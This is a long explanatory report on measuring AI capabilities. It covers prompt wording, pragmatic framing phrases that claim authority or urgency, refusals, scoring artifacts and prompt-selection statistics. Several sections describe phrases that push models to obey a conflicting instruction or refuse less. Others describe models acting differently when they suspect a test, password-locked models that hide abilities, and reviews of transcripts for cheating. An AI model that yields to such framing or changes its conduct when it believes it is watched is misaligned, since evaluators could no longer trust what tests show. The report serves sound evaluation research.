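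The three best models' scores varied by 11 to 14 points across layouts, and the ranking of the layouts was much less stable. Part of the variation in scores is probably luck. With 283 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 100 equally good layouts could easily differ by several points.

No layout was best for every model. On average, Claude 3 Haiku did best with tables in CSV (comma-separated values), GPT-4o mini with JSON, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with XML. Some of the differences between layouts were very small. DeepSeek V3, for example, averaged 80.1% with HTML tables and 80.0% with JSON.

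Any user could choose a table format without knowing the answer, so the format doesn't reveal it, unlike a capital letter on the correct option. If a model reads a table correctly in one format but not in another, it can read the table. After ruling out scoring as the cause of the difference, the evaluator should use a format that works for that model.

### Urgency, authority and favours

A phrase can also emphasize an instruction by giving the model a reason to take it seriously. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) use the term "pragmatic framing" for phrases that affect how a model interprets an instruction without changing what the instruction asks for. They wrote 400 such phrases, three to 19 words long, and sorted them into 13 strategies. Some phrases claim authority ("As your system administrator"), some stress urgency, and some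 imply that the model owes the user a favour ("I've been patient and understanding with you"). They left out threats, which often make models refuse.

Models nearly always follow a simple, harmless instruction, so a phrase that stresses its importance can do little to increase compliance. The researchers therefore gave the models two contradictory instructions. In one pair, for example, one instruction was to describe only the educational value of museum nights, and the other was to describe only their entertainment value. The researchers wrote 50 such pairs, put the phrase before the second instruction, and tested every pair in both orders. Another model classified each response as following the first instruction, the second, both or neither. Its labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 responses they checked by hand.

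Without any phrase, the five models tried to follow both instructions 87.2% of the time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they followed only the second.

| Model | No added text | Nonsense text | Meaningful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.0 | 42.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.0 | 21.3 | 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 14.2 | 26.6 |
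| Average | 3.8 | 26.3 | 46.9 |

The nonsense text, dummy Latin of similar length put in the same place as the meaningful phrases, was a sham control. It accounted for slightly more than half of the 43-point difference between adding no text and adding a meaningful phrase. Without this control, the whole difference would have seemed to come from the meaning of the phrases. Qwen models sometimes used the dummy Latin as a heading, so it may have worked partly by making the second instruction look like a new section.

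The remaining 21 points are good evidence that meaning matters as well. The strategies also ranked similarly across the five models, with an agreement of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, appeals to a returned favour led the models to follow only the second instruction 63% of the time, compared with 62% for claims of status and 52% for urgency. The weakest strategies were hypothetical questions, at 25%, and claims that other AI systems had already done the task, at 26%, which were no better than nonsense.

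The phrase's position also matters. In a preliminary test, response rates varied much less between phrases when the phrases came before the first instruction, and the models still attempted both instructions in more than 60% of cases. The main results are for phrases placed directly before the last instruction, so they may overstate the effect of an urgent phrase at the top of a long prompt.

### Changed choices and improved abilities

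Geng and colleagues chose instructions that the models follow reliably when each appears alone. The phrase changed which of two easy tasks a model carried out, but the models did not learn to do anything new. The experiment therefore measures the phrase's influence on a choice and doesn't show that the phrase helps a model solve a harder problem.

The difference is less obvious when a model chooses between answers. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on checking claims against a fixed set of sentences, using a neutral prompt and one that told the models to look for evidence against the claim. With the second prompt, Mistral 7B recognized 29.9% of the refuted claims, up from 10.8%. But it recognized only 37.7% of the supported claims, down from 70.7%, and its overall accuracy fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. The prompt had mainly made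 the model less likely to call a claim supported, which would have looked like a large gain in ability on a test containing only refuted claims.

A similar prompt did improve Mistral's results on another task, in which the model had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. When the prompt directed it towards contradictions, it found 45.2% of them instead of 18.7%. Its results on the other two kinds of pair changed by about one percentage point or less, and overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.0%. The model could evidently detect more contradictions than it did with the neutral prompt.

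An evaluator can tell these cases apart by checking results for every kind of answer. If a prompt improves results for one kind but worsens them for the others, it has probably moved the model's threshold for giving that answer. An improvement with little loss elsewhere is much better evidence of a latent capability. Most of the effects Kim and colleagues found were shifts with little or no overall gain.

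### Emotional appeals, tips and threats

In 2023, many people began to hope that emotional pressure would improve a model's answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to the prompts for 45 tasks. They reported a relative improvement of 8% on a set of simple tasks called Instruction Induction and 115% on tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark. A relative gain of 115% can be small in absolute terms, since it would raise a score of 4 to 8.6. The models tested, which included ChatGPT and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier.

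Other people recommended offering the model a tip or threatening it. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in 2025 that models tend to do better when users threaten them. In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested tips and threats on hard science questions from GPQA and on questions from MMLU-Pro. The tips and threats generally made no significant difference to the overall score. Their earlier *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) compared a polite request with a command and found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others.

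Both reports found that wording could make a large difference to individual questions, but that it was hard to predict which wording would help. A tester looking for hidden abilities could pick the phrase that led to the right answer for each question, but this requires the answer key. A user who had to choose a single phrase beforehand would gain little or nothing.

The reports are better evidence than the 2023 study for recent models because they tested newer systems and asked each question many times, which reduces the influence of luck. But they used exam questions with short answers, so they provide little evidence about how these phrases affect agents that work for hours. Such an agent can give up early or skip a check, and a phrase stressing the task's importance might make it more persistent. If the phrase did raise an agent's score, the evaluator should compare how much the agent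 wrote and how many steps it took with and without the phrase, because the gain might come from extra work that a larger budget would also have allowed.

### Refusals and the belief in being tested

Many tests of dangerous abilities contain questions that a model may refuse to answer. If the scoring program counts a refusal as a failure, the score depends on how often the model refuses as well as on its ability. Let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses, and *a* the share it gets right among those it answers. The score is (1 − *r*) × *a*. A model with *a* = 60% that refuses half of the questions scores 30%. If a claim of authority in the prompt lowers its refusal rate to 10%, the score rises to 54%, although the model is no better at the task.

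Such a gain still matters, because the lower score understated what the model could do. But the evaluator should report refusals separately, or the 24-point gain will look like a newly discovered skill. Even *a* can mislead, since the questions that a model refuses at first may be harder or easier than the rest. A phrase that overcomes refusals may also stop working. Geng and colleagues point out that one published set of persuasive prompts stopped working on updated models soon after its release.

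A model's interpretation of what a prompt is testing also affects whether it refuses. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning in 500 responses to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they had often led the model to remark that it might be in a test. Some remarks were about its capabilities ("testing if I can follow strict formatting") and others about its safety ("testing my boundaries").

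Averaged over the requests, the model complied 57.3% of the time when it interpreted the request as a test of its capabilities and 25.2% when it interpreted it as a test of its safety. When the researchers altered the model's internal states to make remarks about testing more or less likely, the gap between the two rates was 45.5 percentage points in one case and 23.6 in the other.

Across all the responses, the model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of capabilities and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety. A belief that its capabilities are being tested therefore predicts more compliance than a belief that its safety is being tested, but less than when it doesn't mention a test.

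These figures don't show that the remarks caused the refusals, since some requests may have provoked both. To test this, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about testing, and let the model continue 50 times for each of 52 requests. When the remark was simply that the user might be testing it, the model refused 58.7% of the time. The rate was 70.7% when the remark described the test as one of "my ability to refuse", and 48.8% when it described a test of the model's "ability to follow complex instructions".

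Comparing the extremes overstates the effect of belief alone, because a thought about the ability to refuse is close to an instruction to refuse. But 10 of the 11 specific remarks changed the refusal rate in the expected direction compared with the plain remark. The exception was the thought that the user might be testing "if I can generate such content", which led to slightly more refusals. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern, including the exception.

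The results give little support to the idea that an evaluator could get fuller answers by announcing a test of the model's abilities. The responses that the researchers edited had originally ended in refusal 42.3% of the time, and all the inserted remarks raised that rate, even those about capabilities. The remarks were inserted into the model's reasoning, so an announcement in the prompt might work differently. But on questions that a model is inclined to refuse, any mention of a test could lower the score.

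## Telling a hidden capability from an artifact of the prompt

If a model scores higher when some words in the prompt are in capitals, it may have an ability that the plain prompt failed to bring out, or the gain may have nothing to do with the ability under test. The plain prompt's score can't distinguish these explanations, because a latent capability and an absent one can look the same in ordinary behavior (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*). The evaluator has to vary the prompt further and see how the gain changes.

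### Having an ability without showing it

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. A prompt affects a model roughly as the lighting affects Kevin, and Harding and Sharadin call both background conditions.

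This suggests a simple definition: a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use this definition, but they themselves reject it because it counts coincidental success as a capability. Kevin may have memorized these particular vases and their labels, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

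They therefore count only the outputs that are best explained by the model working on the task. One way to check is to change the question. The answer should change if 24 replaces 23, but not if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

The account treats the prompt's style as a background condition, which the evaluator holds fixed while varying the question. To find out whether a model can add when the prompt is repeated, the evaluator repeats every prompt and changes the numbers and wording inside it. Otherwise, a model whose answers depend on capitals or repetition would appear to fail the check, because neither changes the question.

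Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three reasons why a competent model might fail. First, the test may demand something beyond the ability being tested. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank in which models often did better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities than when they asked which was better English. Second, the model may have too little computation before it must answer. Third, another process may interfere, as in a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made errors because memorized answers interfered. Emphasis might work by reducing interference, for example if a model tends to answer a more familiar version of the question, but nobody has shown this.

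*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper on whether language models have minds, treats a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity. Evaluators should likewise treat a higher score as good evidence of an ability only if an artifact of the prompt doesn't explain the score equally well.

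For testing purposes, a model has a latent capability if it does not show the ability under ordinary prompts but succeeds reliably, on new items as well as the original ones, when given some input that carries no information about the answers. The ban on such information excludes the instruction to output 57, and the need for success on new items excludes Kevin's memory for vases. The reliability required depends on the harm the ability could do, since a single success may be enough to cause concern about some abilities. A single failure means much less because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, it may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer. The paper looks instead for stable patterns across groups of similar items.

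### Six ways to gain points without gaining ability

- The emphasis gives away the answer, as when capitals mark the correct option.
- The new prompt leads the model to answer in the form that the test requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying problem: a model that can't respond in the format of a test may still assign a higher probability to the right completion.
- The scoring rule misreads answers. A program that takes the first capital letter standing alone as the model's choice would record A for "A careful reader would choose C", and a small change in wording could make this error more or less common.
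- The model favors a certain letter or position, and the new prompt happens to shift that preference towards the correct options.
- The new prompt helps the model recall test items that it saw in training, together with their answers.
- The model refuses fewer questions.

These artifacts need different corrections. If the emphasis revealed the answers, the higher score is misleading and the evaluator should discard it. The same applies if the higher score came from option bias or, in a test of reasoning, from recall. But if the plain prompt led to refusals or badly formatted answers, the plain score is misleading, and an evaluator who went back to it would underestimate the model. Scoring errors can distort either score.

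METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction in its elicitation guidelines. It calls refusals, simple formatting mistakes and scoring bugs "spurious" failures, and tells evaluators to fix them or count the affected runs as successes. It calls failures such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept "real", and says evaluators should let any that remain on the final test stand. METR bases these categories on experience and describes its recommendations as informed guesses.

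### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of a prompt's apparent effect comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in their instructions, the required answer format and whether they labeled the options with letters or numbers.

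The researchers scored the responses in two ways. The first was the conventional method, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options on multiple-choice tests and, on most open-ended tests, used a program to compare the model's answer with the correct one. In the second, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each written response and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

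On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the conventional score of the small model Gemma 2 ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the average was 90% and the standard deviation only half a point, so Gemma could evidently answer the questions with any of the templates. One template asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". If the scoring program compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, it does so when the model is about to write "I", which may explain such low scores.

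Conventional scoring also made comparisons between models unreliable. Changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. The table shows how well the four models' rankings agreed between templates on average, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
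| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figures for the judge are higher, at 0.90 or above on all three benchmarks, because they include three commercial models. Those models were presumably much better than the open ones, which makes any ranking more stable. When only the same four models are compared, the judge still greatly improved agreement, but the rankings on GPQA's hard questions remained unreliable.

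Good scoring doesn't always require a language model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the conventional program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its rankings agreed as well as the language-model judge's did (0.96 for both).

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. This is convincing for average scores. But the judge reads a response the model has written, which can include some explanation before the answer, while the conventional method on multiple-choice tests uses only the model's probabilities for the answers. Part of the stability gained by switching to the judge may therefore come from letting the model write.

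The conclusion is much weaker for individual questions. As a check on the judge, three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma 2 was either right with every template or wrong with every template on 86% of the questions from ARC-Challenge, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, which is harder. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Whether Gemma was right depended on the template for nearly half of the GPQA questions, but the gains and losses mostly canceled out. Many of these changes may be from one guess to another, so they don't show that the model knew the answers.

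The study shows that an evaluator should check the scoring before looking for a more interesting explanation. It doesn't show that gains from repeating the question or putting words in capitals are scoring errors, because none of the multiple-choice templates made those changes.

### Working through a 200-item test

In a hypothetical test of 200 four-option questions, a model gets 80 right (40%) with the plain prompt. The tester then adds a line in capitals after each question, restating the words that seem decisive, such as "THE SAMPLE IS FROZEN". The model now gets 104 right (52%). It correctly answers 36 questions it had missed before and misses 12 it had answered correctly. Chance would rarely produce a split this uneven, and the tester tried no other prompts.

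The model may be able to answer these questions but tend to miss a condition, which would make this a hidden capability. But the tester knew the answers and may have chosen words that give them away. The scoring program may have parsed some of the answers to the plain prompt incorrectly. Or the questions may have been in the training data, and the restated words may help the model reproduce the answers.

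The table shows the percentage of correct answers that further tests might find in each case. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the plain prompt and the second for the prompt with the added line. Every test except the neutral line and the two directly below it uses words chosen by someone who has not seen the answers.

| Test | Overlooked condition | Answers given away | Answers misread | Items memorized |
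|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral line of equal length | 41 | 40 | 51 | 41 |
| Random words from the question | 43 | 41 | 52 | 47 |
| Words from a random wrong option | 38 | 27 | 51 | 41 |
| Words chosen without the answers | 51 | 42 | 52 | 51 |
| The same line three times | 55 | 43 | 52 | 52 |
| New questions | 39, 50 | 41, 42 | 40, 52 | 31, 32 |
| New questions without options | 19, 33 | 21, 22 | 36, 36 | 8, 9 |
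| New questions, plain prompt, after light fine-tuning | 51 | 42 | 52 | 32 |

With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about seven points, so small differences in the table mean nothing.

**A sham control of equal length.** The neutral line matches the original in length, position and capitals, but it contains only a general remark about the test. If it raises the score to 51%, the wording didn't cause the gain. The cause could be the scoring, as in the table, or the extra token positions, which let some models compute more before they answer. The tester therefore shouldn't dismiss the gain yet.

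If the neutral line has no effect, the tester can rule out length and appearance, at least for that text and that model. The other three explanations in the table are still possible, including that the tester gave the answers away. Padding with periods did not help in Leviathan and colleagues' experiment, but filler might still help other models.

To check whether the choice of restated words matters, a tester can restate random words from the question, or the wrong part of it, instead of the chosen words. If that helps as much, the benefit doesn't come from drawing the model's attention to a particular condition.

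Restating a wrong option in capitals tests more directly whether the model treats emphasis as a hint. With the plain prompt, the model answers 120 questions wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so the model should pick a randomly chosen one on about 40 questions. If restating that option in capitals raises the number to 90, the model is following the emphasis, and the original gain could have had the same cause. This doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because a model that knows the answer might still follow the emphasis.

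Dillitzer and colleagues included something close to this control in their study of capital letters. In two styles, they put the correct answer in lowercase and everything else in capitals or alternating case. They report that drawing attention away from the answer this way lowered accuracy. But the correct answer was still the only text in its style, so a model could have avoided it because it looked different.

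**Emphasis placed without knowledge of the answer.** Someone who has seen neither the options nor the answer key chooses which words to emphasize. This is the most important test for an experiment on emphasis because it directly checks whether the input carries information about the answers. If the original score was 52%, a new score of 51% would support a real capability, while 42% would mean that most of the gain came from the tester's knowledge. At 46%, about half of the gain would remain, and the tester should report 46% instead of 52%.

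An expert who chooses which words to emphasize can reveal part of the solution even without seeing the answer key. Someone who emphasizes "frozen" because the whole problem depends on it has already done some of the reasoning, much as Chen and colleagues did when they sorted premises into the order of the proof. A fixed rule, such as putting every number and every "not" in capitals, avoids this. The tester could also ask the model to choose the words in a separate step, so that no hints come from outside the model.

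The tester can measure a dose-response curve by giving the line once, twice, three times and so on. In Greenblatt's experiments with repeated problems, accuracy rose with the first few copies and then leveled off. A similar curve here would suggest that the amount of emphasis matters. If one copy of the line raises the score to 52% and further copies add nothing, the line may have had an all-or-nothing effect, perhaps by changing the format of the answers.

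The shape of the curve is weak evidence by itself. One clear reminder might be enough to make a model notice a condition, so a real capability could also produce a flat curve. Repetition makes a hint more obvious, so words that give away the answer could produce a rising curve. The test is more useful if the tester also varies the length of the neutral line. If the curves for the reminder and the neutral line rise together, the cause is probably length.

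**New items.** After settling the prompt and the scoring, the tester writes 200 new questions of the same kind. If the model memorized the original questions, the added line no longer helps, and the plain score may also fall, from 40% to 31% in the table. The plain score could also fall because the new questions are harder, so the change in the gain from the added line is better evidence of memorization.

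Models may have memorized published tests. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning. They also point out that it is unclear how much an evaluator must reword an item to rule out memorization. Writing new questions takes more work but largely avoids the problem.

The new set has to be large enough to measure the gain reliably. If the true gain is 12 points, a test on 200 new questions will usually measure a gain between 5 and 19 points. With only 50 questions, the result could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 25 points, so a failure to reproduce the gain would be little evidence against it.

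**Open-ended versions** of the questions rule out option bias and lucky guesses among four letters. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation on letter preferences, that the model either can answer a question or picks a letter at random. The share it can answer is then its score minus 25, divided by 75. A score of 40% means it can answer 20% of the questions, and 52% means it can answer 36%. If the gain is real, the open-ended scores should be near 20% and 36%, or 19% and 33% on the slightly harder new questions in the table.

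Converting a multiple-choice test to open-ended questions means removing the options and rewriting any question that begins "Which of these". Scores will probably be lower on the new version, since a model with partial knowledge can often eliminate some options when it sees them, and an open question may require a skill that the original test did not. A gain on open-ended questions is therefore good evidence of a capability, but the lack of a gain is weaker evidence against it.

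**Reading the transcripts.** The tester reads the responses to the 48 questions on which the result changed. In the misread-answers case, 24 of the 36 apparent gains are questions that the model had already answered correctly with the plain prompt, but in a form that the program rejected. The other 12 gains cancel out the 12 losses. Correct scoring raises the plain prompt's score from 80 to 104, the same as with the added line. The line did not change the number of right answers, but the model was 12 percentage points better than the tester had thought.

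If the model had been overlooking a condition, its explanations should often ignore the frozen sample with the plain prompt but should take it into account with the added line. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not show how it arrived at an answer. If the model answers with a single letter, the tester can check little beyond refusals and formatting.

A person can read 48 short answers in full, but not thousands of long agent runs. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, described how it reviews transcripts. It was mainly looking for cheating, but such reviews also reveal problems with tools and tasks. CAISI uses several language models as reviewers and has people check what they flag. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms more easily than find missed cases. The reviewers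 became more reliable when CAISI told them whether the model had succeeded and what the intended solution was.

Refusals need an additional check, because a model may give a vague or incomplete answer instead of refusing openly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the common alternative of testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has not trained to refuse. If the added line raises that version's score too, fewer refusals can't explain the increase.

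**Light fine-tuning** means training a finished model a little further, on a few questions of the same kind with plain prompts and correct answers. If the model already has the ability, this small amount of training should bring it out. *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

The tester can measure how "light" the training was using Donoway and colleagues' excess description length. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. The tester then subtracts the finished model's average on new questions from each of these values and adds up the differences. If the difference starts at 0.5 bits, shrinks to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the next four examples and then disappears, the total is 1.5 bits. If it starts at 0.5 bits but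 shrinks evenly to zero over 500 examples, the total is about 125 bits. Both models might end up at 52%, but the first needed so little information that it probably had the ability already.

Fast learning can also be an artifact. Donoway and colleagues show that a model can improve early in training just by learning the format of the answers. In the table, light fine-tuning raises the score to about the same level whether the model had overlooked conditions or the program had misread its answers. The sham control, the emphasis on other words, the open-ended questions and the transcripts distinguish the two cases much better, so the tester should correct the scoring before training anything.

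This order puts the easiest tests first, since most of the early ones only require running the same questions again. Reading a few dozen transcripts before starting is still sensible, because a scoring error would distort all the other results. A tester can also try the whole procedure on a model with a known hidden ability. METR suggests using a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained such models to compare elicitation methods.

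### Cases that resist the division

Gains from extra computation are hard to classify. A count from 1 to 300 carries no information about the answer to an arithmetic problem, yet it helped Claude Opus 4.5 across hundreds of problems. By the working definition, the additional problems the model solved are evidence of a latent capability. But one could object that the count supplied something the model lacked, as pen and paper do for a student who can't do a calculation mentally.

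Millière and Rathkopf would say that the student was competent all along. Their clearest example from AI is an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "blank" were too big. Given the same prompt, the model favored "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds.

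Taken far enough, this view would imply that a model is competent at anything it could work out with unlimited time. A practical limit is to count only what the people in question could supply. Anyone can paste in a row of numbers, so an evaluation for misuse should include what the model can do with them. A system that makes hundreds of calls to a model and combines the results is different. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating especially complex scaffolding as part of a new model that needs its own evaluation.

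Whether a gain is an artifact can also depend on what the user knows. In the case where the tester gave the answers away, the model scored 52% when someone who knew the subject chose the words and 42% when someone who didn't chose them. The gain is an artifact if the evaluator wants to know what the model can do for a novice. But it might be a real benefit to an expert who can identify the decisive condition and still needs help with the rest. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and a safety decision may depend on the latter.

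Recall is an artifact only in some tests. A model that has memorized the solution to a reasoning problem has not shown that it can reason. But if the test measures whether a model can provide dangerous information, a memorized answer does as much harm as one the model worked out. Harding and Sharadin make much the same point with their example of Kevin, who could do a perfectly good job for an auctioneer selling only vases Kevin had seen before.

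Some changes help on one kind of task and hurt on another. METR calls these tradeoffs and gives the example of an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its token budget. Emphasis could cause the same problem by making a model notice one condition and neglect the others. METR allows evaluators either to correct such failures wherever they occur or to look for a general fix on practice tasks and accept the failures that remain. The choice affects the score, so the evaluation report should state it.

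The hardest case for the definition is a model that never attempts a task. Suppose training against harmful requests worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. The model might still succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin concede that one would want to say the training had removed the ability. Current training is much less effective than this, since certain prompts can get around it and a small amount of fine-tuning can undo it. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computation such fine-tuning requires.

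## Choosing the best of many prompts without inflating the score

The tester in the 200-question example tried only one added line, but most testers try many prompts and keep the best one. That prompt's score is usually too high, even if the prompt doesn't hint at the answers and the scoring is correct, because the highest-scoring prompt tends to be one that benefited from chance on these particular questions. Testers can estimate this error and avoid most of it.

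### Comparing two prompts question by question

McNemar's test, which Leviathan and colleagues used for repeated prompts, is a paired comparison that uses only the questions whose results changed between two prompts. If the prompts are equally good, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the numbers of gains and losses should differ only by chance.

With five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5's rise from 45.2% to 51.2% on Greenblatt's 907 competition problems was a net gain of about 54. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* gives a *p*-value of 5.69 × 10⁻⁷ from a paired t-test, a close relative of McNemar's test. A net gain of 54 produces that *p*-value only if roughly 120 results changed, which means about 87 gains and 33 losses. The counts in this table are therefore inferred, not reported:

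| | Right with five copies | Wrong with five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Right with one copy | 377 | 33 |
| Wrong with one copy | 87 | 410 |

McNemar's test divides the difference between gains and losses by the square root of their sum, which gives 54/√120, or about 4.9 standard deviations. Two equally good prompts would produce a split this uneven about one time in a million.

Pairing greatly reduces the uncertainty here because Greenblatt tested both prompts on the same problems. If he had tested them on separate sets of 907 problems, the six-point gain would have had a standard error of 2.3 points and a *p*-value of about 0.01. Most of that uncertainty would have come from the possibility that one set was harder than the other.

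It is also worth reporting how many individual results changed, because a small net gain can hide many changes. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and compared the results before and after. On 49 questions about which statements count as hearsay in American law, the new prompt led GPT-4.1 Mini to correct seven wrong answers but miss six questions it had previously answered correctly. On a test of following instructions, the same model had 12 gains and two losses, a split that would occur only about once in 80 tries if the prompts were equally good. GPT-4o-mini's average score on general knowledge questions rose by two points, but its 31 gains and 23 losses are well within the range of chance.

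Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on 42 questions, and one result differed even though they had set the model to avoid random choices. Random changes like this go in both directions, so they don't bias McNemar's test. But because of them, any one of the 87 gains is weak evidence that repetition helped on that question.

### The highest of ten scores

Suppose a tester runs ten prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 40% with each prompt. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 47.5%, or 7.5 points too high.

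This assumes that the ten results are independent, but they all use the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help any prompt beat the others. Only the part of the luck that differs between prompts inflates the winner's lead. If the results for any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

*e*ₖ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √(1 − ρ),

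where *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of questions, and *e*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). With a correlation of 0.7, the inflation falls from 7.5 points to 4.1. The inferred counts for Opus 4.5 give a correlation of 0.74 between one copy and five, so the lower figure is probably more realistic for small changes to a prompt.

The table shows the inflation in percentage points for 100 questions and a true accuracy of 40%.

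| Prompts tried | Independent results | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 6.7 |

Using four times as many questions would halve every figure. Most of the inflation comes from the first few prompts, so picking the best of only five still inflates the score.

If some prompts really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case, in which the overstatement shrinks in proportion to the share of score variance that comes from true differences between prompts. If ten scores have a standard deviation of six points and half of their variance is real, the winner will beat the mean by 9.2 points on average, and 4.6 of those points will be due to luck.

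Even a tester who tries only one new prompt can inflate a score by reporting the result only if the prompt does better. Suppose a prompt truly lowers accuracy by three points, and the comparison has a standard error of three points. The prompt will appear to help about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 1.6 points in those cases. A reader who sees only those cases would conclude that a harmful prompt was useful.

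*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the winning prompt's score consistently overstated performance across 11 open models. An ordinary confidence interval didn't correct this because it was centred on the same inflated score.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the tester may prefer a low score. Reporting the lowest score from ten equally good prompts understates the model's capability by as much as reporting the highest overstates it, and the same precautions guard against both errors.

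### Counting a question as solved if any prompt solves it

A tester looking for hidden abilities might count a question as solved if the model gets it right with at least one of ten prompts. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses make this count almost useless. If a model guesses at random among four options, independently for each prompt, at least one of its ten answers will be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 40% with one prompt but more than 95% by this count.

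A real model often makes the same guess with different prompts, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the tester wouldn't know by how much. Open-ended questions reduce the problem because a random guess is rarely right, though a model that switches between two answers will still get credit if either is right.

The count makes sense when the user can check the answers. A programmer can run ten versions of a program against a set of tests and keep the one that passes. An attacker who tries ten prompts to exploit a software flaw can see which exploit works. For these users, the model's useful ability is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Someone who asks ten times which of four chemicals to use and gets three different answers has no such way to choose among them. If checking is expensive or dangerous, the tester should count only as many attempts as the user could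 reasonably check.

Even then, the gain may come from making ten attempts rather than from varying the prompt. The tester can check this by running the plain prompt ten times with random sampling switched on. If that solves as many questions, varying the prompt added nothing.

For users who can't check answers, the tester can combine the ten prompts without the answer key, as any user could, for example by taking the model's most common answer to each question.

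### Tuning on some questions and reporting on others

The most effective precaution is to split the questions into a development set for tuning the prompt and a test set for measuring the final score. In the example with ten equally good prompts, the winner would score about 47.5% on 100 development questions, or 44% if the results were correlated. It would score only about 40% on new questions, because its higher development score was due to luck.

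Mitra and Mahmud measured this drop in 17 runs that produced a new prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the development questions, which were used to choose the prompt, but by only 5.2 on the test questions. One of the hearsay prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 96% on 25 development questions, but the model answered only one more test question correctly with it. The development score reflected the optimizer's feedback as well as luck, since GPT-5 saw the development questions and their answers while it rewrote the prompt.

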